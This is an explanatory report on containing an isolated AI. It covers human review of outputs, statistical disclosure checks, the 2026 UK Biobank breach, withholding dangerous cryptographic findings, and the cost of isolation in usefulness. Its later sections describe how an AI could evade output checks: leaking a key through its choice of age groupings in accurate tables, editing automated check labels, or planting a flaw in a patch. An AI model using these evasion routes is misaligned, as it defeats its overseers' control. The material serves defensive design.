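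Operators could also show each reviewer only part of an output. One might check the code while another reads the explanation, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the code review. But harmless-looking parts can combine into something harmful, as with two oracles that each give half of an answer, so at least one person or program has to examine the whole output.

A second reviewer, like a second proof checker, helps less when both make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful outputs, and half of those would fool any reviewer. Then about 5.3% of harmful outputs would get past both, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent, and adding a third reviewer would barely help. The State Department's reviewers shared an error in this way when they misread the same guidance. Choosing reviewers with different training, and keeping them from discussing an output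 before they decide, should reduce the overlap.

Two reviewers also reject more good work than one. If each independently rejects 10% of good patches and both must approve, 19% of good patches are rejected. If a good fix is worth $8,000 after a two-day review and each reviewer costs $1,500, the average value after reviewer costs falls from $5,700 with one reviewer to $3,480 with two.

Managers can test their reviewers by planting harmful outputs among the real ones. If reviewers catch all 100 planted examples, their miss rate on that kind of output is probably below 3%. The test gives little evidence about how well they would catch kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

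Operators can also write the rules before anyone reads the output. The US order requires an official who classifies information to be able to describe the damage from disclosure, and a company could similarly require its reviewers to name a permitted purpose for each release. The company would have to reverse some of the order's defaults. If reviewers are in doubt about an AI's output or miss a deadline, the output should stay inside, whereas an agency that takes too long over a 25-year-old record loses its claim to secrecy. Exceptions should go to someone who hasn't read the AI's arguments. Similarly, when the public interest might justify releasing information that still qualifies as secret, the order refers the question to the agency head or a senior official.

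Reviewers have to make some decisions before a question is asked. Suppose the engineer asks whether the cipher that protects her company's payments has a weakness. If the reviewers would release a "no" but withhold a "yes", she can infer a "yes" from their silence. To avoid this problem, US agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself secret. The reviewers could do the same only if they also withheld a "no", which would leave the engineer without an answer even when the cipher was sound.

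## What happens when research results leave sealed data platforms?

Before research results leave a sealed data platform, trained staff usually check that the results don't reveal anything about an individual. The platform keeps confidential records on computers it controls, and researchers may take out only approved results, such as tables and charts. This checking is the best-documented civilian practice for letting useful results out of isolation. It works well for tables made by honest researchers and less well for trained models. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes a large platform that had no such check. In April 2026, people offered its participants' health data for sale online.

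### How a harmless table can identify someone

Suppose a researcher wants to publish this table about a clinic's 700 adult patients:

| Age | Diabetes | No diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 3 | 197 | 200 |
| 40–64 | 41 | 259 | 300 |
| 65 and over | 56 | 144 | 200 |
| All | 100 | 600 | 700 |

The 3 is the risky number because any further fact about such a small group describes only a few people. If another table showed that all three also take an antidepressant, anyone who knew a young diabetic at the clinic would learn that this person takes one. Platforms therefore suppress counts below a threshold. OpenSAFELY, which runs research on the records of family doctors in England, hides counts of 7 or fewer and rounds the rest to the nearest 5.

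Hiding only the 3 in the diabetes column would not protect it, since a reader could calculate it as 100 − 41 − 56. UK Biobank tells researchers who suppress small counts to leave them out of the totals too. It tells those who round counts to calculate totals from the rounded values. Rounded to the nearest five, the column becomes 5, 40 and 55, with a total of 100.

Two tables can also be safe separately and reveal a person together. Say the clinic publishes figures for its patients aged 40 to 64 twice, a month apart:

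| | March 1 | April 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 42 | 43 | 1 |
| No diabetes | 258 | 258 | 0 |

If one person in this age group joined the clinic in March and nothing else changed, subtracting one table's count from the other's reveals that the new patient has diabetes, even though no count in either table is close to a threshold.

Rounding to the nearest five doesn't always help. Here 42 becomes 40 and 43 becomes 45, so a reader who knows that only one person joined still learns that person's diagnosis. Counts of 40 and 41 would both have become 40, hiding the change. Adding one person changes the rounded number for one starting count in five. To catch these cases, a checker has to compare each new table with everything already released, including tables from other projects. Reviewers of classified information call this problem compilation.

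Other rules cover results that aren't counts of people. A total can expose whoever contributed most of it. If three clinics spent a total of $10 million and one of them spent $9 million, one of the others that spent $500,000 can subtract its own spending and estimate the large clinic's to within about 6%. A maximum or a dot on a scatter plot is usually one person's value. A percentage has to come with the count it was calculated from, because "50%" might mean one patient out of two.

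### Differential privacy

These rules stop the attacks that their designers thought of. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead limits what any attacker can learn, whatever else that attacker knows. It applies to a program M that adds random noise to its answers. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

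Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε (epsilon) is small, the program is almost equally likely to give any particular result with either database, so the result reveals very little about that person. For a count, a program can achieve this by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 0.1, each published count is wrong by 10 on average, so nobody could tell from it whether the clinic had 42 diabetics or 43.

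The inequality also limits how much a result can justifiably change a suspicion. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a worker has a certain disease. After seeing a result with ε = 1, the employer can't justifiably raise that estimate above 2.7%. With ε = 5, the limit is 60%.

Each release uses up some of the protection. If one answer has ε₁ and a second has ε₂, with separate noise for each, their probabilities multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The pair therefore has a combined ε of

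ε₁ + ε₂

A platform can set a total limit, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when researchers reach it. A budget of 1 allows ten counts with an average error of 10 each, or a hundred counts with an average error of 100 each. Without a budget, a researcher could get around the noise by asking for the same count 10,000 times and averaging the answers, which would reduce an average error of 10 to about 0.1.

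In medical research, an error of 10 would ruin a study of a disease with 30 known patients. Organizations that want accurate results therefore tend to choose large privacy budgets. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census data used to draw voting districts, and at that value the inequality allows one probability to be about 330 million times the other. An attacker might still learn little in practice, but the Bureau has to show that by testing, because such a loose bound doesn't guarantee it.

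### How working platforms check results

On OpenSAFELY, researchers write their analysis code using made-up patient records, and the platform runs that code on the real ones. Two trained people then check the results before anything leaves. Most checks take under 30 minutes, and most requests get an answer within seven days. If each checker needs half an hour, a request takes one hour of work, so nearly all of a seven-day turnaround is waiting.

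The UK's Office for National Statistics also requires two independent checkers, for a research service with more than 800 projects.

Much of this work is repetitive, since somebody has to compare hundreds of cells with the same threshold. A group of UK universities and data platforms built a set of tools called SACRO, for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, to do that part:

1. The researcher produces a table or a statistical model with nearly the same command as usual, but through SACRO.
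2. The software calculates the counts behind each number and compares them with the limits the platform has set.
3. It labels the output as passing, failing or needing review. The researcher can suppress the failing cells or ask for an exception and explain why.
4. A checker sees the output, the label and the explanation together, and decides whether to release it.

With the software, a checker no longer has to ask how many patients are behind a percentage, and researchers can correct mistakes before they submit. But the software's label for one table can't account for a table that another team published last year, and charts and written conclusions still need a person to check them. To settle how useful this kind of checking is, the SOAR trial would have to measure the hours that checkers save and the share of revealing outputs that the software labels as passing.

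An isolated AI that ran SACRO itself could perhaps edit the labels, so its operators would have to run the software on a separate machine.

### Why are trained models harder to check?

A growing number of researchers want to take out a trained model instead of a table. Suppose the engineer's company has its isolated AI train a fraud detector on real payments, and she needs to install the detector outside the isolated system. The thresholds used to check tables don't apply to it. Unlike a table cell, a single weight in a neural network usually has no known meaning, so a checker can't tell from reading the weights which customers they describe.

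A model can also be large enough to hold all the confidential data. Fifty yes-or-no diagnoses for 500,000 people take 25 million bits, while a neural network with 10 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes 320 million bits. Training doesn't normally copy the records into the weights, but a network can memorize unusual ones. Some simpler models store records by design. A nearest-neighbor model classifies a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so anyone who receives the model also receives that data.

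UK Biobank sees a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on its records into reproducing them. Attackers may also learn about a person without recovering their record. In a membership inference attack, they give the model the person's details and check how confident its prediction is. Models are often more confident about cases they trained on, so high confidence suggests that the person was in the training data. If every patient in that data had cancer, showing that someone was among them reveals their diagnosis.

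SACRO includes a package for this problem, which runs simulated attacks on a model before release. A successful attack is a good reason to keep the model on the platform, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release, because someone may invent a better attack afterward. Researchers can train a model with differential privacy to guarantee protection against future attacks too, but the added noise usually makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for small groups of patients.

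The cautious alternative is to leave the model on the platform and release only a few test scores, such as how often it was right. Those scores are enough for a scientific paper, but the engineer needs the model itself to detect fraud.

### UK Biobank's missing check

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. When it opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded the data, without names or addresses, to their own computers and signed a contract to keep it secure and delete it after their projects. In 2021 the charity opened an online platform to all its researchers, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the only way for most of them to use the data.

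The platform blocked downloads of files that the charity supplied but allowed downloads of files that researchers had created, so that they could take out their results. No person or program checked the contents of those files. A user could open the patient data, change it slightly, save it as a new file and export it as a result, and the only safeguards against this were a rule and a training course.

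The charity says it follows the Five Safes, a widely used set of principles for research data that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. For "safe outputs", it reviewed researchers' publications, but by then the files behind a publication had already left the platform.

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank by email that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants, and one of those described records for all 500,000. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

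The hospitals involved offered explanations for two of the three cases. In one, a postgraduate student used a colleague's login, exported the data and listed it for sale. In another, a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. The third case remains partly unexplained. The charity first traced a screenshot in the listing to a project at one Beijing hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller came from a project in Shanghai. The charity has few ways to verify what the hospitals told it.

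Neither the student nor the temporary employee was registered on the project, so vetting researchers didn't help. The charity's monitoring also missed the listings, and its independent risk expert thought the charity might never have found out about them without the email. A check on the exported files would have worked regardless of who was logged in.

Sources disagree about how much harm the data could do. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that the data could include sex, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. The volunteers were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, which gives 360 possible months of birth. Sex and month of birth together would narrow 500,000 people to about 700 on average, and the approximate date of an operation might then identify one of them. An expert quoted by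 the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, says the Guardian showed that two data points can be enough to identify someone. UK Biobank replies that the participant in the Guardian's example cooperated, and that it knows of nobody identified without such help. That is only partly reassuring, because a relative or an employer may know the same two facts.

Checks can't recover data that has already left the platform. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted the data they downloaded. Researchers have also accidentally posted participant data when publishing their analysis code, which many journals ask them to share.

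### What a limit on file size would have stopped

The charity suspended the platform on April 23. At first it planned to reopen within weeks, monitor exports daily, and put a "strict limit" on the size of exported files, according to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports that an automated check of the files was due around the end of the year.

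A size limit could have stopped someone from taking the whole database in one file, but not from taking part of it. Unlike model weights, the private data worth protecting is often smaller than the useful results. One yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 500,000 people fits in 62.5 kilobytes. A genetic study that tests 10 million points in the genome and reports 50 characters for each one produces a 500-megabyte file, which is 8,000 times larger.

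Under a stricter condition in the June report, the platform would stay closed until the charity had a system for checking outputs. People would check them at first. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking all their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. It is therefore buying an automated system in two parts, one to hold files that researchers want to export and an AI-based "decision engine" to check whether they contain participant data. The report's summary says the automated system is due in early 2027, but its detailed timetable has the decision engine ready between April and June.

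### What may researchers export now?

Over the summer the charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a reopening in stages from September, as Collins explains in *UKB-RAP* (2026). Researchers would be able to analyze data at first but not download any results. The rules have changed several times since 2012:

| Period | What researchers could or can take out |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Participants' data without names, and results |
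| 2021 to mid-2024 | The same, except whole genome sequences |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | Results, with no check of the files; participants' data in a few exempt projects |
| From April 23, 2026 | Nothing, because the platform is closed |
| Reopening, first stage | Nothing, though analysis can resume |
| Reopening, second stage | Some results, after a manual check with limited capacity |
| Reopening, third stage (planned for early 2027) | All results, after an automated check |

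The platform had not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank had made access depend on outside experts' assurance that the platform was secure, on approval from the bodies that supply health records, and on each institution meeting its obligations, including deleting old downloads. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also mentions controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

On October 22, Collins wrote that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the charity was still waiting for official approval in mid-November. The reopening seemed closer by November 26, when University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a December 16 session on the staged reopening and what they can take off the platform. Under the published plan, researchers who regain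 access can't export anything until the manual check starts.

Researchers have lost at least half a year. The closure interrupted their calculations, and they wrote to the charity about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funders' milestones. The charity is covering the cost of data storage and interrupted calculations, and it has extended every project by six months, but the extension doesn't help students whose own funding has run out. The charity has also stopped accepting applications for new projects and aims to resume in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next addition of data in the first half of 2027. Records from family doctors, which the government approved for research in February, must wait for the output check.

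Few participants withdrew in response. By May 22, 158 of the about 425,000 people the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. An earlier controversy over researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

A manual check from the start would have been expensive, but closing the platform to everyone was expensive too. OpenSAFELY's design would have avoided much of the problem because its researchers don't handle the real records. The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argues that this approach, which sends code to the data, goes further than anything the June report recommends.

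### Would these checks work on an isolated AI?

A company could easily repeat UK Biobank's mistake by blocking its isolated AI from exporting the files that contain the AI's weights or customer records, but letting it export anything it writes itself. The AI could then copy the records into a new file and export that. To prevent this, the company has to check the contents of every file, whoever or whatever created it.

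Other parts of the practice carry over less well to isolated AI systems. Checkers on a data platform know exactly which records are secret, so they can compare an output with them. They also have explicit rules to apply, whereas nobody has such rules for a newly discovered weakness in a cipher. Most researchers are also honest, and they risk their careers and their institution's access if they cheat, so checkers mainly look for accidents.

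An AI could deliberately leak a customer's record through tables that are all accurate and pass the platform's checks. If it can divide customers into age groups in 32 equally sensible ways, its choice sends 5 bits with each table, so 26 tables could carry a 128-bit encryption key. Suppressing low counts wouldn't stop this. Differential privacy wouldn't either, because adding noise to the counts doesn't hide which age groups the AI chose.

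The remedy is to keep the AI away from the secret, as OpenSAFELY does with its researchers. The isolated AI could write its analysis using made-up payments, and a trusted program on another machine could run it on the real ones. The AI could still write a hostile question, such as how many customers with a certain name and address owe more than $1,000. The true answer would be 0 or 1, but if the trusted program added noise with ε = 0.1, the published number would reveal almost nothing. The program would also have to enforce the privacy budget and keep the exact results from the AI, or the AI could leak them through later questions.

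The engineer could get most of her payment report this way, since it consists of counts of failed payments. The same method wouldn't make her forty-line patch any safer to install, because the AI can write a harmful line without seeing any real payments.

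## When should a correct but dangerous finding be held back?

Operators should hold back a correct finding for as long as releasing it would help attackers more than it would help the people who can fix the weakness. Proving that the finding is correct doesn't settle this, and can make its release more dangerous. If an isolated AI discovers how to break the cipher that protects a company's payments, a mistake in the attack might make it harmless, but a machine-checked proof assures any criminal who obtains it that the attack works.

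AI companies made several decisions in 2026 about whether to hold back correct but dangerous findings. The models involved were unreleased or restricted to selected users, and not necessarily isolated, but the operators of an isolated AI would face the same choices about its findings.

### Five choices

Suppose the AI in the locked room finds a flaw in a web server program that thousands of companies use. The engineer's company has five main choices:

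| Choice | Who can act on the finding | Who can check it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Everyone, including attackers | Everyone | Attacks start before repairs |
| Publish the claim without the method | Anyone able to stop using the program | Nobody outside | Panic, and a hint to attackers |
| Tell affected parties first | The program's makers | The makers | A leak, or makers who do nothing |
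| Give access to a few | The chosen few | The chosen few | Everyone else stays exposed |
| Keep it secret | The company alone | Nobody outside | Somebody else finds the flaw |

The company can also move from one choice to another. Security researchers commonly tell a program's makers first, set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish the details afterward. The deadline gives the makers time to write a fix and discourages them from ignoring the report. This suits the web server because one team can fix the program and send the new version to everyone who uses it.

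### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered on its own, during tests of unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer US encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries.

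They had gone to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Some other companies learned of the problem privately. The head of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wrote in a post that his company had received a briefing. Tsai (2026) reproduces the post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government secrets, publicly urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the new standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices also said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the faster move the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind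 US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto). Anthropic and OpenAI released their own statement three days later.

The makers of a web server can repair a flaw before anyone else knows about it, but no single maker can repair a weakness in widely used mathematics. Every affected bank, hospital and phone company has to replace the old method in its own systems, and nobody can tell that many organizations in confidence. A public warning that didn't explain how the attack works was probably the only way to reach them all. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, expect to finish replacing the old method in their own systems in the first half of 2027, so less prepared organizations may need much longer.

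The warning also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, while the price of bitcoin plunged. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

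Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, blames the secrecy. He writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who know the details can't discuss them, and that those who speak out risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement, and its reassurance seemed to be about different research that Anthropic had published openly. Soghoian fears that organizations will now rush their upgrades and take down important systems in the process.

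Announcing that a weakness exists can also help attackers, even without details. Experts soon began publishing guesses about which algorithms were weak, based partly on which ones the NSA advised operators to remove. Even if the guesses are wrong, anyone searching for the weaknesses now knows that they exist and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. If an attacker had 16 systems to study and the announcements ruled out 12, only four would remain.

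### Why did Anthropic publish its attack on HAWK?

Four months earlier, on July 28, Anthropic had published in full an attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's process for choosing post-quantum standards. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the attack, which significantly weakened the scheme. Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. PostQuantum.com later reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published.

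No working system used HAWK, so publishing the attack exposed nobody. It also came in time to keep a weak design from becoming a standard that millions of people would depend on. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this kind of attack, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

Publication also let outsiders check the result. Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack like this one is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. That may help explain why the designers could act within a day. In December, by contrast, organizations had only the word of the companies and the government when deciding whether to start an expensive upgrade.

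Whether an attack is practical matters, as well as whether people use the affected system. On November 30, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which some organizations already use. The research included a theoretical attack, but Caputo and colleagues reported that independent cryptographers judged it impractical. By contrast, the attack on HAWK was practical but had no victims. The companies haven't fully explained why they withheld the December findings, but it was probably because the findings affect systems in use and could lead to practical attacks before people have replaced those systems.

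Encryption has another problem that signatures don't, because replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A medical record sent in 2026 might still embarrass the patient in 2040. Publishing the method after everyone has upgraded could therefore still do harm, so it is hard to say when the secrecy should end.

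### Project Glasswing and the repair queue

Anthropic used a different approach for flaws in ordinary software. After showing that Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws without human help, it restricted the model in April 2026 and gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. This let them find flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI made a comparable choice in September, announcing that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

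Finding software flaws turned out to be much faster than fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security company VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 5,083 flaws that had been reported to software maintainers, of which only 217, or 4%, were marked as fixed. If maintainers had made those repairs evenly over the seven months from April, they would have fixed 31 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,866 would take another 13 years.

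This projection is crude, because some fixes may be missing from the ledger and many of the remaining flaws may be minor. But even a correct report takes time to handle. A maintainer, who may be a volunteer, has to understand the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it.

The operators of an isolated AI could release its findings only as fast as people can repair the flaws. Unlike most egress limits, this one would count flaws instead of bits. The operators could send the most serious flaws first, each with a patch proposed by the AI, and hold the others until the maintainers were ready. But the patches would need their own checks, since a model that can find login flaws can also add one to a patch.

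The unreleased reports would also be a valuable secret, and small enough to leak quickly. At 2,000 characters each, all 4,866 could be leaked in 81 minutes under the limit of 16,000 bits per second calculated earlier for model weights.

Holding reports back to spare maintainers also makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws before they are fixed. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If they are right, adding people to fix flaws would help more than slowing the reports.

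### Can the US government order secrecy?

Two US laws let the government keep new knowledge secret even when a private person discovers it, but neither clearly covers a mathematical weakness in a cipher.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the stronger of the two. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under this law, certain information about nuclear weapons, called restricted data, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working alone. No official has to classify it. Anyone who communicates it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can be fined or imprisoned. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

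In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before. A judge temporarily blocked publication. Later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

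Zhang and Henderson argue that the same reasoning could apply to an AI that assembles a bomb design from public sources. A model's weights might be restricted data if anyone who downloads them can retrieve the design. If developers keep the weights private and filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would count as restricted data. An isolated AI's output could then be illegal to release as soon as the model writes it, before any reviewer has read it. The operators might need official permission to show it to a reviewer.

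The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can restrict inventions in any field, but only through patent applications. If the head of a government agency considers that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office must order the invention kept secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a peacetime order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it each year at the agency's request. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. If the applicant and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just.

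Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, calculates that an average of 6,115 secrecy orders were in effect each year over a recent five-year period. Most concerned inventions made by the government or its contractors, and only about 15 new orders a year applied to private inventors. Challenges are rare, with USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimating five petitions a year to cancel an order and 20 to permit disclosure or change one. Applicants may not know why the government chose their invention, which makes an order hard to contest.

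An AI company could avoid this law by not applying for a patent. It has little reason to patent a weakness in someone else's cipher, and mathematics alone can't be patented. Nestor adds that changes in 2013 gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before applying, so the information may already be public when the government first sees it.

The ordinary classification system also doesn't cover a discovery that a company makes with its own money and staff, because it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it.

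Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused cryptography research with AI at the NSA's request, according to two people cited in a Reuters story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA has also proposed that people doing sensitive work of this kind hold security clearances, and that the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

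Binding rules would probably face a court challenge. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified blocking publication in advance. Nestor thinks secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional for similar reasons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has nevertheless said the government is right to decide who sees this research and when.

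### Arguments for and against withholding

The best argument for withholding is that operators can publish a secret later but can't take back something they have published. How much protection this gives depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. Suppose a repair takes R months and others would find the weakness after M months on average, with the same chance of finding it in every month that it stays unknown. Publishing the method immediately leaves users exposed for all R months. If the finder tells only those who can make the repair, users are exposed for an average of

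R − M(1 − e^(−R/M))

If a repair takes six months, secrecy cuts the exposure to about three weeks when M = 24, but only to 3.4 months when M = 3. In the second case, full publication would leave users exposed for less time if it led people to finish the repair in three months. The formula understates the value of secrecy in one respect, because it counts exposure to a single discoverer as just as bad as exposure to every criminal.

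A short M is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI also defended continued testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. These arguments are stronger against stopping research than against delaying publication, since a company can keep looking for weaknesses without publishing how to exploit them.

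Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. American physicists voluntarily stopped publishing work on nuclear fission early in the Second World War. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped and took this as evidence of a bomb project. If AI companies that had regularly published attacks on ciphers stopped doing so, rivals could draw a similar conclusion.

Withholding a finding also gives power to the few people who know about it. The NSA could use a weakness to read foreign messages, so it has a reason to want other people's systems repaired slowly. The US government has a procedure for weighing such uses against public safety, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favors secrecy. According to Geo News, some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Anyone who knew about the December warning in advance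 could have profited from the fall in bitcoin's price.

Outsiders can't correct a mistake in a finding they haven't seen. British officials confirmed that the undisclosed discovery exists, which is better evidence than the companies' word, but they didn't publish anything that others could test. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it. The briefed experts could confirm how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it, though each person added could leak the details.

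The operators of an isolated AI could adopt the same arrangement in advance by choosing outside experts and setting a date to reconsider each withheld finding. They can also often release an instruction instead of the finding. If the AI breaks the payment cipher, the reviewers can tell the engineer to replace it by Friday. She would guess that the old cipher was weak but wouldn't learn how to break it. Other companies may use the same cipher, though, so the reviewers would still have to decide when to warn them.

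## How much usefulness does isolation cost, and how can limits be combined?

Isolation reduces an AI's usefulness only a little when a task ends in a single answer that people can check before they use it. It reduces usefulness most when the AI has to act on outside systems many times, because each action needs its own release. Operators can recover some of the lost usefulness by moving users and data inside the isolated environment, and they can reduce the harm that gets out by combining checks. But a shortage of reviewers to do the checking can delay useful work as much as any technical limit.

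### What has to cross the boundary?

The number of releases a task needs often affects its usefulness more than the size of each one:

| Task | What has to leave | Releases | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: is the fault in this module? | 1 bit | 1 | Very little |
| Forecast: how many payments will fail next week? | One number | 1 | Little, unless it needs live data |
| Proof: can this patch charge a customer twice? | 1 bit, if only the verdict leaves | 1 | Little, unless people want to study the proof |
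| Program: a forty-line patch | 12,800 bits | 1 per version | Some, through review and delay |
| Research report: ten pages on payment fraud | About 240,000 bits | 1 per draft | Some, since the AI can't look up new sources |
| Agent's work: running the payment system for a week | Every outside action | Hundreds or more | Most |

The last column is a judgment, but the delays behind it are simple to calculate. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. If each of the AI's replies waited half an hour for a check, the writer would wait six and a half hours.

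Agents can lose far more time. In a typical session with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a person sends about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If all 40 actions affected outside systems and each waited half an hour for a check, the session would take 20 hours longer. The work itself might take only three minutes, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

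People can avoid some of this delay by changing how they work. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt instead of 13 rounds. The engineer could send in her source code, instructions and tests together, let the AI write and test ten versions of the patch inside, and ask to release only the last one. But she would lose the chance to correct a misunderstanding early.

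### Which uses suffer most?

Much of what people ask AI to produce is text for people to read. In Anthropic's data on chat, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance, while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) says that about 20% of users of its agent, Codex, are knowledge workers rather than developers, and that these workers mainly make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. An isolated AI could do most of this work from documents that users supply, though it couldn't check today's prices or news.

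Isolation would limit some uses of coding agents more than others. Anthropic classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. People wrote, fixed or tested code in 56% of them, planned changes or explored existing systems in 14%, and produced analysis or prose in 13%. An isolated AI could do much of that work on a copy of the files. The other 17% of sessions involved operating software, such as deploying a program or monitoring a running system, which is much harder to do in isolation. That share grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026, so isolation would hinder a growing part of these users' work.

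In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted about 177,000 publicly available agent tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

Isolation wouldn't necessarily destroy 65% of the value of agents. Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Many action tools also edit files, which an isolated AI can do inside its own environment. The loss is greatest for tools that have to reach somebody else's system, such as a bank's.

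Operators could also concentrate their checks on actions that people can't undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, so operators would hold back and check about one action in 125. But Claude classified each action separately, and a reversible action can have irreversible effects. For example, a company can remove a line of code that lets strangers log in without a password, but it can't take back the customer records they have already copied.

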